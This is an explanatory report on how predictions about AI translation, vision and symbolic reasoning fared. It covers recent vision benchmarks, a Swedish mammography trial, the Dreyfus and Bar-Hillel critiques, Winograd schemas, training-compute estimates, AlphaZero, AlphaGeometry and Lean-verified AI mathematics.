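Naming objects and comparing faces are no longer demanding tests. In a study published in 2018, the best program did as well as forensic examiners at comparing faces. Most current tests are for multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. Such a model typically cuts the image into small squares, turns each square into a vector and processes these vectors together with the words of the question.

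*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 puzzles that need almost no knowledge, unlike identifying the dog breeds in ImageNet. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model in January, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. The table shows the best score by any model on some of the tasks. The scores for individual tasks are rough because there are only about 18 puzzles of each kind.

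| Task | Adults | Best model, January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow lines that cross | 100% | 83.3% |
| Continue a pattern of rotations | 100% | 70.0% |
| Say how a solid looks from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% |
| Solve a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% |
| Find the same figure among near-copies | 80.0% | 26.5% |
| Count stacked blocks, some of them hidden | 100% | 20.5% |

On a 20-question version, Gemini did better than a group of three-year-olds but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points. Yet it does very well on university-level questions about diagrams. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines. Chen and colleagues think that the models turn the picture into something like a description and lose details that are hard to put into words. In one of their examples, Gemini traced a tangled line by describing its path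 ("curves down", "goes left") and switched to a different line at a crossing.

The gap narrowed within months. Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reports that a fairly small model it released in August scored 65.7%, compared with 28.9% for its predecessor. The new model scored 85.6% with an aid labelled "CI", probably a code interpreter, which would let it enlarge or measure parts of the picture instead of relying on its initial reading of it. Some of the gain may also come from training on similar puzzles, which are easy to collect once a benchmark becomes popular.

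A harder test, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It contains 2,876 questions that three people had independently answered correctly and that models did not find easy. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the eight models tested, with 65.6%, even though a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. Because the easy questions were removed, models score lower than they would on everyday pictures. The result proves that models fail on some questions people can answer, but it doesn't show how often people would run into such failures. None of the eight models came from Google or Anthropic.

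The gaps varied widely by type of question. GPT-6 Astra solved 90% of the questions about shapes and 84% of those about following lines, but only 27.5% of those about counting, which was still the best counting score of the eight models. In one picture, 106 rings were the same colour as a marked ring, but four leading models gave counts from 16 to 171. All four also said that a fox facing forward was looking at the viewer, although its eyes were turned to the left.

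The models also read the word "cirto" in a comic-book bubble as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt. People sometimes see the word they expect instead of the one printed, which is why misprints survive proofreading, but the three people who checked this question read the letters correctly. Bar-Hillel had complained that translation programs couldn't use expectations about the world, but in this case the models relied on such expectations too much.

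*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared people and models on judgements about solid objects. People averaged 70.0% and the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 51.5%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 36.7%. The best models did better than people at deciding whether an object would fit into a given container, the judgement required by Bar-Hillel's box and pen example. But when asked for the exact count of every colour on an object, the best model got 7.2% right, compared with 93.3% for people. Models given the correct counts in writing were 99.4% accurate, compared with 40.8% when they answered from pictures of the same objects. For these questions, at least, the models had trouble getting exact information out of the picture, not reasoning about it.

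### Reading mammograms

Medical images suit machines better because there are few categories, experts have labelled many images, and a program doesn't get tired. The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI (HealthDay, 2026).

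In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, according to Lund University, a program gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual two readers. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, according to the medical reference service epocrates, so the higher detection rate did not bring more false alarms. An interim report in 2023 had found that AI reduced the reading work by 44%.

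A cancer counts as missed in these percentages if a doctor diagnosed it between that screening and the next. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Combining these rates with the percentages gives about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening with AI and 5.0 without. Most of the improvement in the percentages therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it can't show how well the AI would do alone.

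## Why did the predictions about translation and vision prove wrong?

The predictions failed mainly because the critics assumed that people would have to give a machine its knowledge as explicit facts and rules. They were right that a translator needs to know about the world and that nobody could write all of that knowledge down. But neural networks can learn much of it from text and pictures that people produced for other reasons. Nobody could have shown this in 1960, because training the 2012 image network on an IBM computer of the time would have taken more than a million years.

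### Which premises held up?

Bar-Hillel's first premise, that choosing the right meaning of "pen" takes knowledge that is in neither the sentence nor the dictionary, has held up well. Programs based on dictionaries and grammar never became reliable at such choices. The programs that make them well were all trained on far more text than they would need just to learn vocabulary and word order.

Bar-Hillel wrongly assumed that translation depended on somebody entering this knowledge. Cyc's staff spent decades trying to enter it and never finished, so he was right about the difficulty.

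In *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, Martin and Williams (2025) reconstruct Dreyfus's reasons for doubting chess programs. A program could follow every line of play, which would take far too long. It could use a mathematical shortcut, like the one for winning the matchstick game nim, but nobody knew of one for chess. Or it could use rules of thumb from expert players, but Dreyfus thought experts couldn't put what they knew into rules.

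Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in 1997, also used a method that isn't on this list. It stored 700,000 grandmaster games. If the current position had come up in one of them, Deep Blue gave the move played there a bonus based on how often players had chosen it, how strong they were and how their games had ended. None of those players had to explain the move. Deep Blue still depended heavily on search, so the stored games illustrate the idea better than they explain its victory.

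Statistical translation used people's past decisions in the same way. Each sentence pair from the Canadian parliament records the choice of a translator who knew what the speaker meant, and IBM's program could learn from that choice without being given the reason for it. Ordinary text also helps, because writers describe toy boxes in playpens far more often than in fountain pens.

Bar-Hillel was also right that people know too many facts to list. Dreyfus added that even a complete list would be useless, because no machine could search it every time a word was ambiguous. But a neural network doesn't keep a list. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) mentions language models with 100 billion parameters that trained on half a trillion words. That is five words per parameter, too much text for the model to store word for word, although models do memorise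 some passages. Training therefore favours patterns that cover many sentences. For example, something that doesn't fit in one container won't fit in a smaller one, whether it is a trophy, a picture on a page or a quart of milk.

The last premise, that programs couldn't generate their own features, was close to true in 1960. The exception Dreyfus pointed to, Uhr and Vossler's program, recognised only five letters. Backpropagation made the premise false for small networks in the 1980s, and AlexNet made it false for photographs in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper by Krizhevsky and his colleagues, reports that removing any one of the network's five convolutional layers made the results worse, even though each held no more than 1% of the parameters. The network was therefore using several stages of learned features.

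These features often don't correspond to anything a person would name. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, 1988) describes an early example, a network that Geoffrey Hinton had trained on family relationships. A few of its units roughly matched ideas such as generation and nationality, but most had no clear meaning.

### The Winograd schema challenge

One sentence about a pen is a poor test, because a programmer can always add a rule for it. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, proposed a systematic version. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in only a word or two:

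- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. As with the box and the pen, the reader has to know something about sizes and containers. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and asks what the pronoun refers to. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it does no better than guessing.

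Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by simpler means. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" doesn't qualify, because pills can't be pregnant. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" doesn't qualify either, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. These rules made the pairs hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 285 sentences.

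A language model can take the test by replacing "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and choosing the more probable sentence. Scores rose quickly once researchers used large pretrained models, as the table shows. The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) and the others from Kocijan and colleagues.

| Date | Test | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
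| 2016 | 60 similar pronoun problems, in the only competition ever held | 58% |
| 2018 | The 285 standard sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 273 of the standard sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | Unpublished sentences in a set called WNLI | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | 273 of the standard sentences | 90.1% |
| For comparison | People | About 95% |

Most of the 2016 entrants had hand-coded the knowledge needed for the published examples, and their programs did no better than chance on new ones. The 90.1% came from RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, after extra training on similar sentences.

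Several researchers had warned that success wouldn't mean much. In a 2011 email to Davis, Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, predicted that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would solve the challenge without any understanding. Trichelair and colleagues later judged that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the test's 273 sentences. In one, something has to be "repaired" after a storm, and it can be guessed to be the roof rather than the fallen tree because people often talk about repairing roofs.

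That weakness explains very little of the final score. A program that got all 37 of those sentences right and guessed on the other 236 would average 155 out of 273, or 57%. Elazar and colleagues made a more damaging criticism in a 2021 paper, blaming the high results on lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and knowledge that had leaked in from the training data. When they corrected for these, the models' scores fell significantly.

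Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and another of the challenge's organisers, accept most of this criticism. They conclude that the test was easy for people and easy to mark but a poor measure of common sense. They now say they were wrong to assume that a machine would have to resolve pronouns the way they thought people do. A model might use the fact that small things fit into large ones to resolve a pronoun, but fail to use it anywhere else.

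This was a reasonable worry in 2022, but later results have weakened it. The vision models described in the last section beat people at judging whether an object would fit into a container, in a test that did not involve pronouns. Elazar's analysis also covered only models trained specifically for the task. Kocijan and colleagues suggested that better tests would use larger tasks with less clear-cut scoring, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it. Translating whole documents for human raters is closer to that kind of task, so the recent translation results are better evidence than any Winograd score.

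Bar-Hillel said that no imaginable program would enable a computer to determine what "pen" meant. If a program does so, his prediction is wrong, whether or not the program understands the sentence.

### Was Dreyfus refuted or confirmed?

The case that Dreyfus was refuted rests on what he wrote about digital computers. His 1965 paper sorted intelligent activities into four areas and listed the kinds of program suited to each. For the second area, which he called "non-formal" and which included translating natural language and recognising varied and distorted patterns, he wrote "None". He added in a footnote that machines able to do such things "could not be digital computers". He also thought that programs were near the limit of what they could do. Today's translation and vision programs all run on digital computers. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, write that recent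 advances have exceeded even optimistic forecasts.

The opposite case starts from Dreyfus's diagnosis of what was wrong with the programs of his day. In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) compares Dreyfus's requirements with modern networks one by one. Dreyfus wanted a system that could recognise skewed and incomplete patterns, take context into account without spelling it out, and judge how typical an example is without going through a list of traits. Wollowski argues that networks do all of this. He is less sure about chess, where the program AlphaZero seems to pick out promising moves much as Dreyfus said people do, but still examines far more positions than a human expert.

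Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* goes further and credits Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* with helping to build the philosophical foundations of deep learning. That is probably too generous, since the Dreyfus brothers' own history traces neural networks to the psychologist Donald Hebb and to Rosenblatt, who was building perceptrons years before Hubert Dreyfus wrote about AI.

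Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought in 1988 that neural networks might vindicate the critique, because their success would suggest that people can act intelligently without a theory of the world in their heads. But they saw a new problem, which was that a network has to treat new examples the way it treated similar ones in training, and somebody has to decide what counts as similar. When a network gives an odd answer, it may have been using a different definition of similarity. The designer can prevent this by restricting what the network can learn, but then some of the intelligence is the designer's. They suggested that a network might need human needs and emotions, and a humanlike body, before it would generalise as people do.

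The first part of this was a good prediction. Image networks trained on ImageNet relied on texture where people rely on shape, which is the kind of hidden difference the brothers described. But scrambling the textures in the training pictures largely corrected this, without giving the networks a body. Language models also translate well without bodies. The brothers had only said "perhaps", but on this evidence a body isn't necessary for translation.

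Some philosophers have since criticised AI on different grounds. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reads Dreyfus as a critic of neural networks as well as symbolic AI, and blames language models' false statements on their lack of any real involvement in the world. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that deep learning avoids the problem of explicit rules, but argues that networks calculate what is relevant without caring about it and can't recognise when a situation calls for commitment instead of probability. This isn't what Dreyfus predicted in 1965, and translation scores can't settle whether it is true.

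Dreyfus wrongly assumed that a machine that works on separate, exact items of data can only deal with separate, exact facts. The numbers in a neural network are exact, but a single number rarely stands for a particular fact. Thousands of them together can represent a vague context without the machine ever having to spell it out. Dreyfus was largely right about programs made of hand-written rules, but he was wrong to extend his conclusion to every program a digital computer could run, including those not yet written.

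### How long would AlexNet have taken in 1960?

IBM's researchers blamed the long neglect of statistical translation on weak computers and a lack of machine-readable text. Both can be roughly quantified.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a formula for the amount of calculation in training:

training compute = operations per forward pass × (1 + backward-to-forward ratio) × number of passes.

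A forward pass produces the network's answer for one example, and the backward pass works out the corrections. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a forward pass through AlexNet takes about a billion multiplications and a billion additions, and a backward pass takes twice as many. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, which makes 108 million passes. The total is

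2 × 10^9 × 3 × 1.08 × 10^8 = 6.5 × 10^17 operations.

The IBM 704, the computer that ran Wang's theorem prover, could do up to 12,000 floating-point additions a second, according to Wikipedia's *IBM 704*. At that rate, training AlexNet would have taken 5.4 × 10^13 seconds, or 1.7 million years. But half of the operations are multiplications, which took longer. Computer History Wiki's *IBM 704* gives 240 microseconds for a basic multiplication, which raises the total to about 3.3 million years. All 123 of the machines IBM built, sharing the work perfectly, would have needed about 27,000 years. The 704 also couldn't have stored the network, since its largest memory held 32,768 numbers and AlexNet has about 60 million parameters.

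The two graphics cards used for the task in 2012 performed about 1.4 trillion operations a second, more than 100 million times the IBM 704's rate for additions.

Better algorithms would not have closed this gap in computing power. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. An IBM 704 using the 2019 methods would still have needed about 75,000 years to reach that accuracy.

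The figures also help explain why translation changed before vision. IBM's group estimated that computers had become 100,000 times faster between 1950 and 1990. A machine 100,000 times as fast as the 704 would have needed 33 years to train AlexNet, but it was fast enough for IBM's much smaller word tables.

Training language models takes even more computation. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest version of RoBERTa took 8.5 × 10^21 operations, about 13,000 times as many as AlexNet. At 12,000 operations a second, that would take 22 billion years.

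### What would the text have cost?

At first, a lack of text was a smaller obstacle than the limits of computers. In his 1960 survey, Bar-Hillel quoted an estimate, which he thought was probably too low, that typing printed Russian into a form a computer could read would cost a quarter of a cent per word, at 20 words a minute. At those rates, the 100 million English words that IBM later obtained from the Canadian parliament would have cost $250,000 and taken one typist about 42 years. The French text would have cost about the same. Bar-Hillel put American spending on machine translation in 1958 at about $1.5 million, so a determined sponsor could have paid for both, but no computer of the time could have made good use of them.

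At the same rates, typing the half-trillion words used to train a large language model would have cost $1.25 billion and taken more than 200,000 years of work. Those words became available because people started writing on computers and putting the results on the web, for reasons unrelated to AI.

In their 2009 article *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google pointed out that programs had made more progress on translation and speech recognition than on many easier language tasks. They attributed this to the supply of examples. People translate and transcribe all the time, so examples of the finished work already exist. Nobody routinely marks the grammar of sentences or the senses of words, so researchers have to pay for those examples.

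"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) argued that simple models with a lot of data usually beat more elaborate models with less. Its example was a set of word-sequence counts that Google had released, taken from a trillion words of web text. The text was full of spelling mistakes and sentence fragments, but it was a million times larger than the carefully prepared Brown Corpus, and the paper argued that this more than made up for its flaws.

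This was good advice in 2009, but it understated how much models could still improve. Counts of five-word sequences can't connect a pronoun to a noun 20 words earlier, however much text they come from, so making that connection took a different kind of model.

### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), attributed most of the progress to computing power. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that 70 years of AI research had followed the same pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helps at first and is satisfying. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from general methods that can use ever more computation, chiefly search and learning.

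Rich Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson" were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Vision researchers had spent years on methods that used edges, cylinder-like shapes and hand-designed features such as SIFT, and deep learning replaced all of them. Sutton called the lesson bitter because people keep hoping that their own insight will bring success.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, which builds in a good deal of human insight. People also choose the architecture and collect the training data, so in his view human ingenuity had moved to a different part of the work.

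Sutton had already allowed for some of this, since his essay mentions convolution as one of the few ideas that modern vision networks keep. He and Brooks disagree partly over what counts as building in knowledge. Knowledge that objects can move around a picture is much less specific than knowledge of what a cup looks like. The record in this report fits Sutton's version better over decades, though Brooks's fits better over a few years. IBM's Candide, for instance, improved when its designers added rules for names and verb forms, but the neural systems that eventually replaced its approach needed none of those rules.

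Max Welling, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, objected that Sutton had left out the role of data. He argued that a model needs little human knowledge when examples are plentiful, but has to rely on it when they are scarce. Translation supports this, since a system for Northern Sámi still used dictionaries and rules in 2026, long after the main systems for French or Chinese had stopped using them.

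### How much came from better algorithms?

Several researchers have tried to measure how much ideas contributed by comparing the compute that older and newer methods need for the same result. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 44 over seven years, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Computers that doubled in speed every two years would have become only about 11 times faster over the same period.

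*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Developers increased compute use even faster, so the paper attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement to compute and the rest to algorithms.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) suggests that this division is less clear than it looks. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and could explain a factor of less than 10. Other innovations described in the literature accounted for another factor of less than 10, leaving most of the gain unexplained.

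Much of the missing gain appeared only at larger scale. The study compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that takes in text one word at a time, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. With this effect included, the study accounted for a factor of 6,930, most of which came from the change from LSTMs to transformers.

Suppose, for example, that a new design with C units of compute does as well as an old one with C^1.2 units. The old design needs about 16 times as much compute as the new one when the new one uses a million units, and about 250 times as much when it uses a trillion. A researcher with a small computer would therefore think the same idea much less important than a researcher with a large one would.

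A lack of either compute or ideas could prevent progress, so it makes little sense to ask for an exact split between them. Today's algorithms would have been useless for translation or vision on an IBM 704, and no amount of compute would let a single threshold unit learn exclusive-or with Rosenblatt's training rule. But the main ideas behind AlexNet, convolution and backpropagation, had been available since the 1980s, while the graphics cards and the million labelled photographs were new. For vision, at least, the missing pieces were compute and data. Translation needed them too, but it also needed attention and the transformer, which researchers didn't invent until 2014 and 2017.

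## What part do symbolic methods play in today's AI?

Symbolic methods now serve mainly as exact tools alongside neural networks. Chess programs still search through possible moves, proof checkers verify the mathematics that language models produce, and the models write and run ordinary code. Most of the hand-written knowledge that once guided these tools is gone. Researchers still disagree about whether a learned system needs built-in symbolic parts or can learn the same abilities from training.

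### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue won its 1997 chess match through massive search and hand-tuned knowledge. It used alpha-beta pruning, could examine about 200 million positions a second, and scored them on some 8,000 features whose weights its designers had set largely by hand.

AlphaZero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, kept the search but learned the knowledge. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each move, and a value that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program then simulates many lines of play. At each position it favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good values so far, and that it has not tried often. A simplified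 version of the rule is

score = average value so far + P × √N / (1 + n),

where P is the network's probability for the move, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all moves in that position. The numbers below are invented, with N = 100.

| Move | P | Tries so far | Average value | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 39 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
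| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

The next simulation tries B because it has led to better positions, although the network rated A higher at first. The search has tried C once and may not try it again for a while, which is how the network limits the combinatorial explosion.

AlphaZero began with random weights and played against itself. Training moved the network's values towards the results of the games, and its move probabilities towards the proportion of times the search had tried each move. The network thus learned to predict, without searching, what a search would find, and the next search started from better estimates. Samuel's checkers program had improved in a similar way, but with features that he had chosen.

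In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion program built along the same lines as Deep Blue, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The two ran on very different hardware, and a fixed minute per move may not have suited Stockfish. But in a later match of 1,000 games under more usual time limits, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well, so only the training method is general.

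Stockfish's developers then borrowed the idea. They added a small neural network in 2020 and removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in 2023, but they kept alpha-beta search.

### A network that proposes and an engine that deduces

AlphaGeometry, another DeepMind system, joins a language model to a symbolic engine that resembles the geometry machine of 1959. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe a loop:

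1. The engine applies its rules to the known facts until it has proved the theorem or can deduce nothing more.
2. If it is stuck, the language model adds something to the figure, such as a new point.
3. The engine starts again with the extra facts.

Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine finds no proof, so the model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Then BD = DC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. All three pairs of sides are equal, so the angles at B and C are equal.

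Choosing D is the hard part, because there are infinitely many points to add and the engine has no rule for adding them. Earlier programs used hand-written heuristics for this, while AlphaGeometry learned from examples that the engine produced. The researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, had the engine deduce what followed, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. If a proof used a point that the theorem didn't mention, such as D in the proof about ABC, they treated the point as a construction for the model to learn. This gave them 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9% of which needed such a construction.

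They tested several combinations on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| System | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine was essential, and learned suggestions helped it far more than hand-written ones. But the test covered only the three quarters of the contest's geometry problems that could be written in the system's notation, and people had to translate them first.

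*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes a successor to AlphaGeometry that reached the level of a gold medallist in geometry. A few months later, in July 2025, a general-purpose model reached that level on the whole contest, scoring 35 points out of 42 according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, with no geometry engine. GPT-4's score of zero was therefore a poor guide to what language models could do eighteen months later.

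### Proofs that a computer checks

By 2026, language models were solving research problems. Their proofs may be long, and a wrong proof can look much like a right one, so the models often write their proofs in Lean as well. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant with a large library of mathematics it has already checked.

In Lean, a proof is a kind of program. For example, a proof that p implies "p or q" is a program that takes any proof of p and returns a proof of "p or q". Lean's kernel checks that every step takes and returns the right kind of thing. Lean's creator stresses that this kernel is small and that other programs can check the same proofs independently (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*). The kernel doesn't have to search for a proof, so it avoids the problem that the provers of the 1950s couldn't overcome, and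 it checks a proof the same way whoever or whatever found it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. In *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, Chen (2026) reports that they fall into 372 groups of results, and that each result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

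A Lean check guarantees only the statement written in Lean, which may not be the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement but reject every proof of it.

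In that case an expert would spot the mistake in two lines of code, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so the proof of the main result has not been checked by machine.

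A checker also can't determine whether a result is new. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Success rates are also hard to work out. In August, OpenAI published ten results that had cost under $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

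Some of the year's largest results have Lean proofs of their main theorem. On 2 December, Anthropic released a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, reports that the proof passed its machine check. The problem is about operators, rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, leaves its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude's paper constructs an operator that has none.

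The exact wording matters because mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the proof, ran it through three independent checkers, and confirmed that the Lean statement is about Hilbert spaces.

People can read those five pages, but nobody has read the 17.4 million lines of Lean in Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in number theory. According to Novaknown, six checkers have confirmed the proof, but nobody can yet explain why it works. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the new tools but worry that rushing to formalize everything in Lean could do lasting damage.

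### Who writes the symbols now

In 1960, symbolic AI was short of people who could write formal rules. Cyc's staff later spent decades writing them. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The two efforts aren't directly comparable, because Claude worked from an existing proof and had a checker to catch its mistakes. No similar checker exists for statements about everyday life.

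Ordinary computer code is the most common symbolic method in today's AI. A language model that has to add up 5,000 figures would quite likely get some digits wrong if it predicted the total directly, but it can instead write a few lines of code, run them and copy the answer. The code is as symbolic as the Logic Theorist, although no person wrote it. It carries out exactly the steps the model wrote, so if those steps skip the first row of a table, the total will be wrong.

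### Does intelligence need symbols?

The best-known case for symbolic methods is Newell and Simon's 1975 lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, combines them into expressions, and has processes for creating, changing and destroying those expressions. An expression can stand for an object or for a process that the machine can carry out. They hypothesized that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

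"Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system could be organised to be intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon presented this as an empirical claim that could be false.

Newell and Simon hypothesised that physical symbol systems are both sufficient and necessary for general intelligent action. If today's neural networks count as intelligent, the sufficiency claim is true almost automatically, because they run on general-purpose computers, which are physical symbol systems. This gives symbolic AI little support, since nobody organised those computers in the way Newell and Simon had in mind. The necessity claim is more interesting, because a trained network contains numbers but no obvious symbols.

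In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that networks have a serious defect as models of the mind, because they don't by themselves explain why thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A symbol system explains this easily, because both thoughts use the same parts and the same rule for combining them. A network might learn one without the other, so if its abilities do come in such pairs, something else must explain why.

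They accepted that a network could be built to run a symbol system, but it would then be only the system's hardware. *Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma: networks either fail to explain systematic thought or explain it by implementing the theory they were supposed to replace.

### An experiment with invented words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested people and a network on the same task, translating made-up words into sequences of colored circles. "Dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Blicket" alternates the circles named on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green.

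The 25 participants had to work out these rules from 14 examples. They then got 80.7% of new instructions exactly right. The network, a small standard transformer, averaged 82.4% in its most systematic training run. It also made some of the same kinds of mistakes, partly because the researchers had included such mistakes in its training.

The network was trained on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated rules. Memorising what a word meant was useless because the meaning changed in the next task, so the network had to learn to work out rules from examples. On another test, an ordinary transformer that had seen "jump" only on its own got 99% of the combinations with "jump" wrong, while the network with the new training got 0.2% wrong. But that network failed completely on a test that needed longer answers than it had practised, and on three kinds of new sentence structure.

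A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could point out that the systematicity came from the researchers, who used a symbolic grammar to generate every task. But the network had no symbolic parts, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about what networks are, not how people train them. The defender could also say that the network must now be implementing a symbol system. That may be right, but if every success can be explained this way, the argument can no longer be used to predict what networks will fail to do.

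Later results support the same conclusion. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network with similar training handled colour and animal combinations that were not in its examples. Like people, it did better when related examples were grouped together than when they were mixed up.

The mathematics of 2025 and 2026 is a harder test, because a new proof has to combine known steps in ways nobody has written down, and one misapplied rule invalidates it. Unlike the Olympiad result, Lean proofs are slightly ambiguous evidence, since the checker rejects failed attempts and the credit belongs to both it and the model.

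### Built in or learned?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, thinks they need built-in machinery for handling variables. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it still put a 0 at the end. The part of the network responsible for the last digit had never been trained to output a 1, and what the other parts had learned about copying didn't carry over to it. A person would have guessed the rule "repeat the number", which works for any input.

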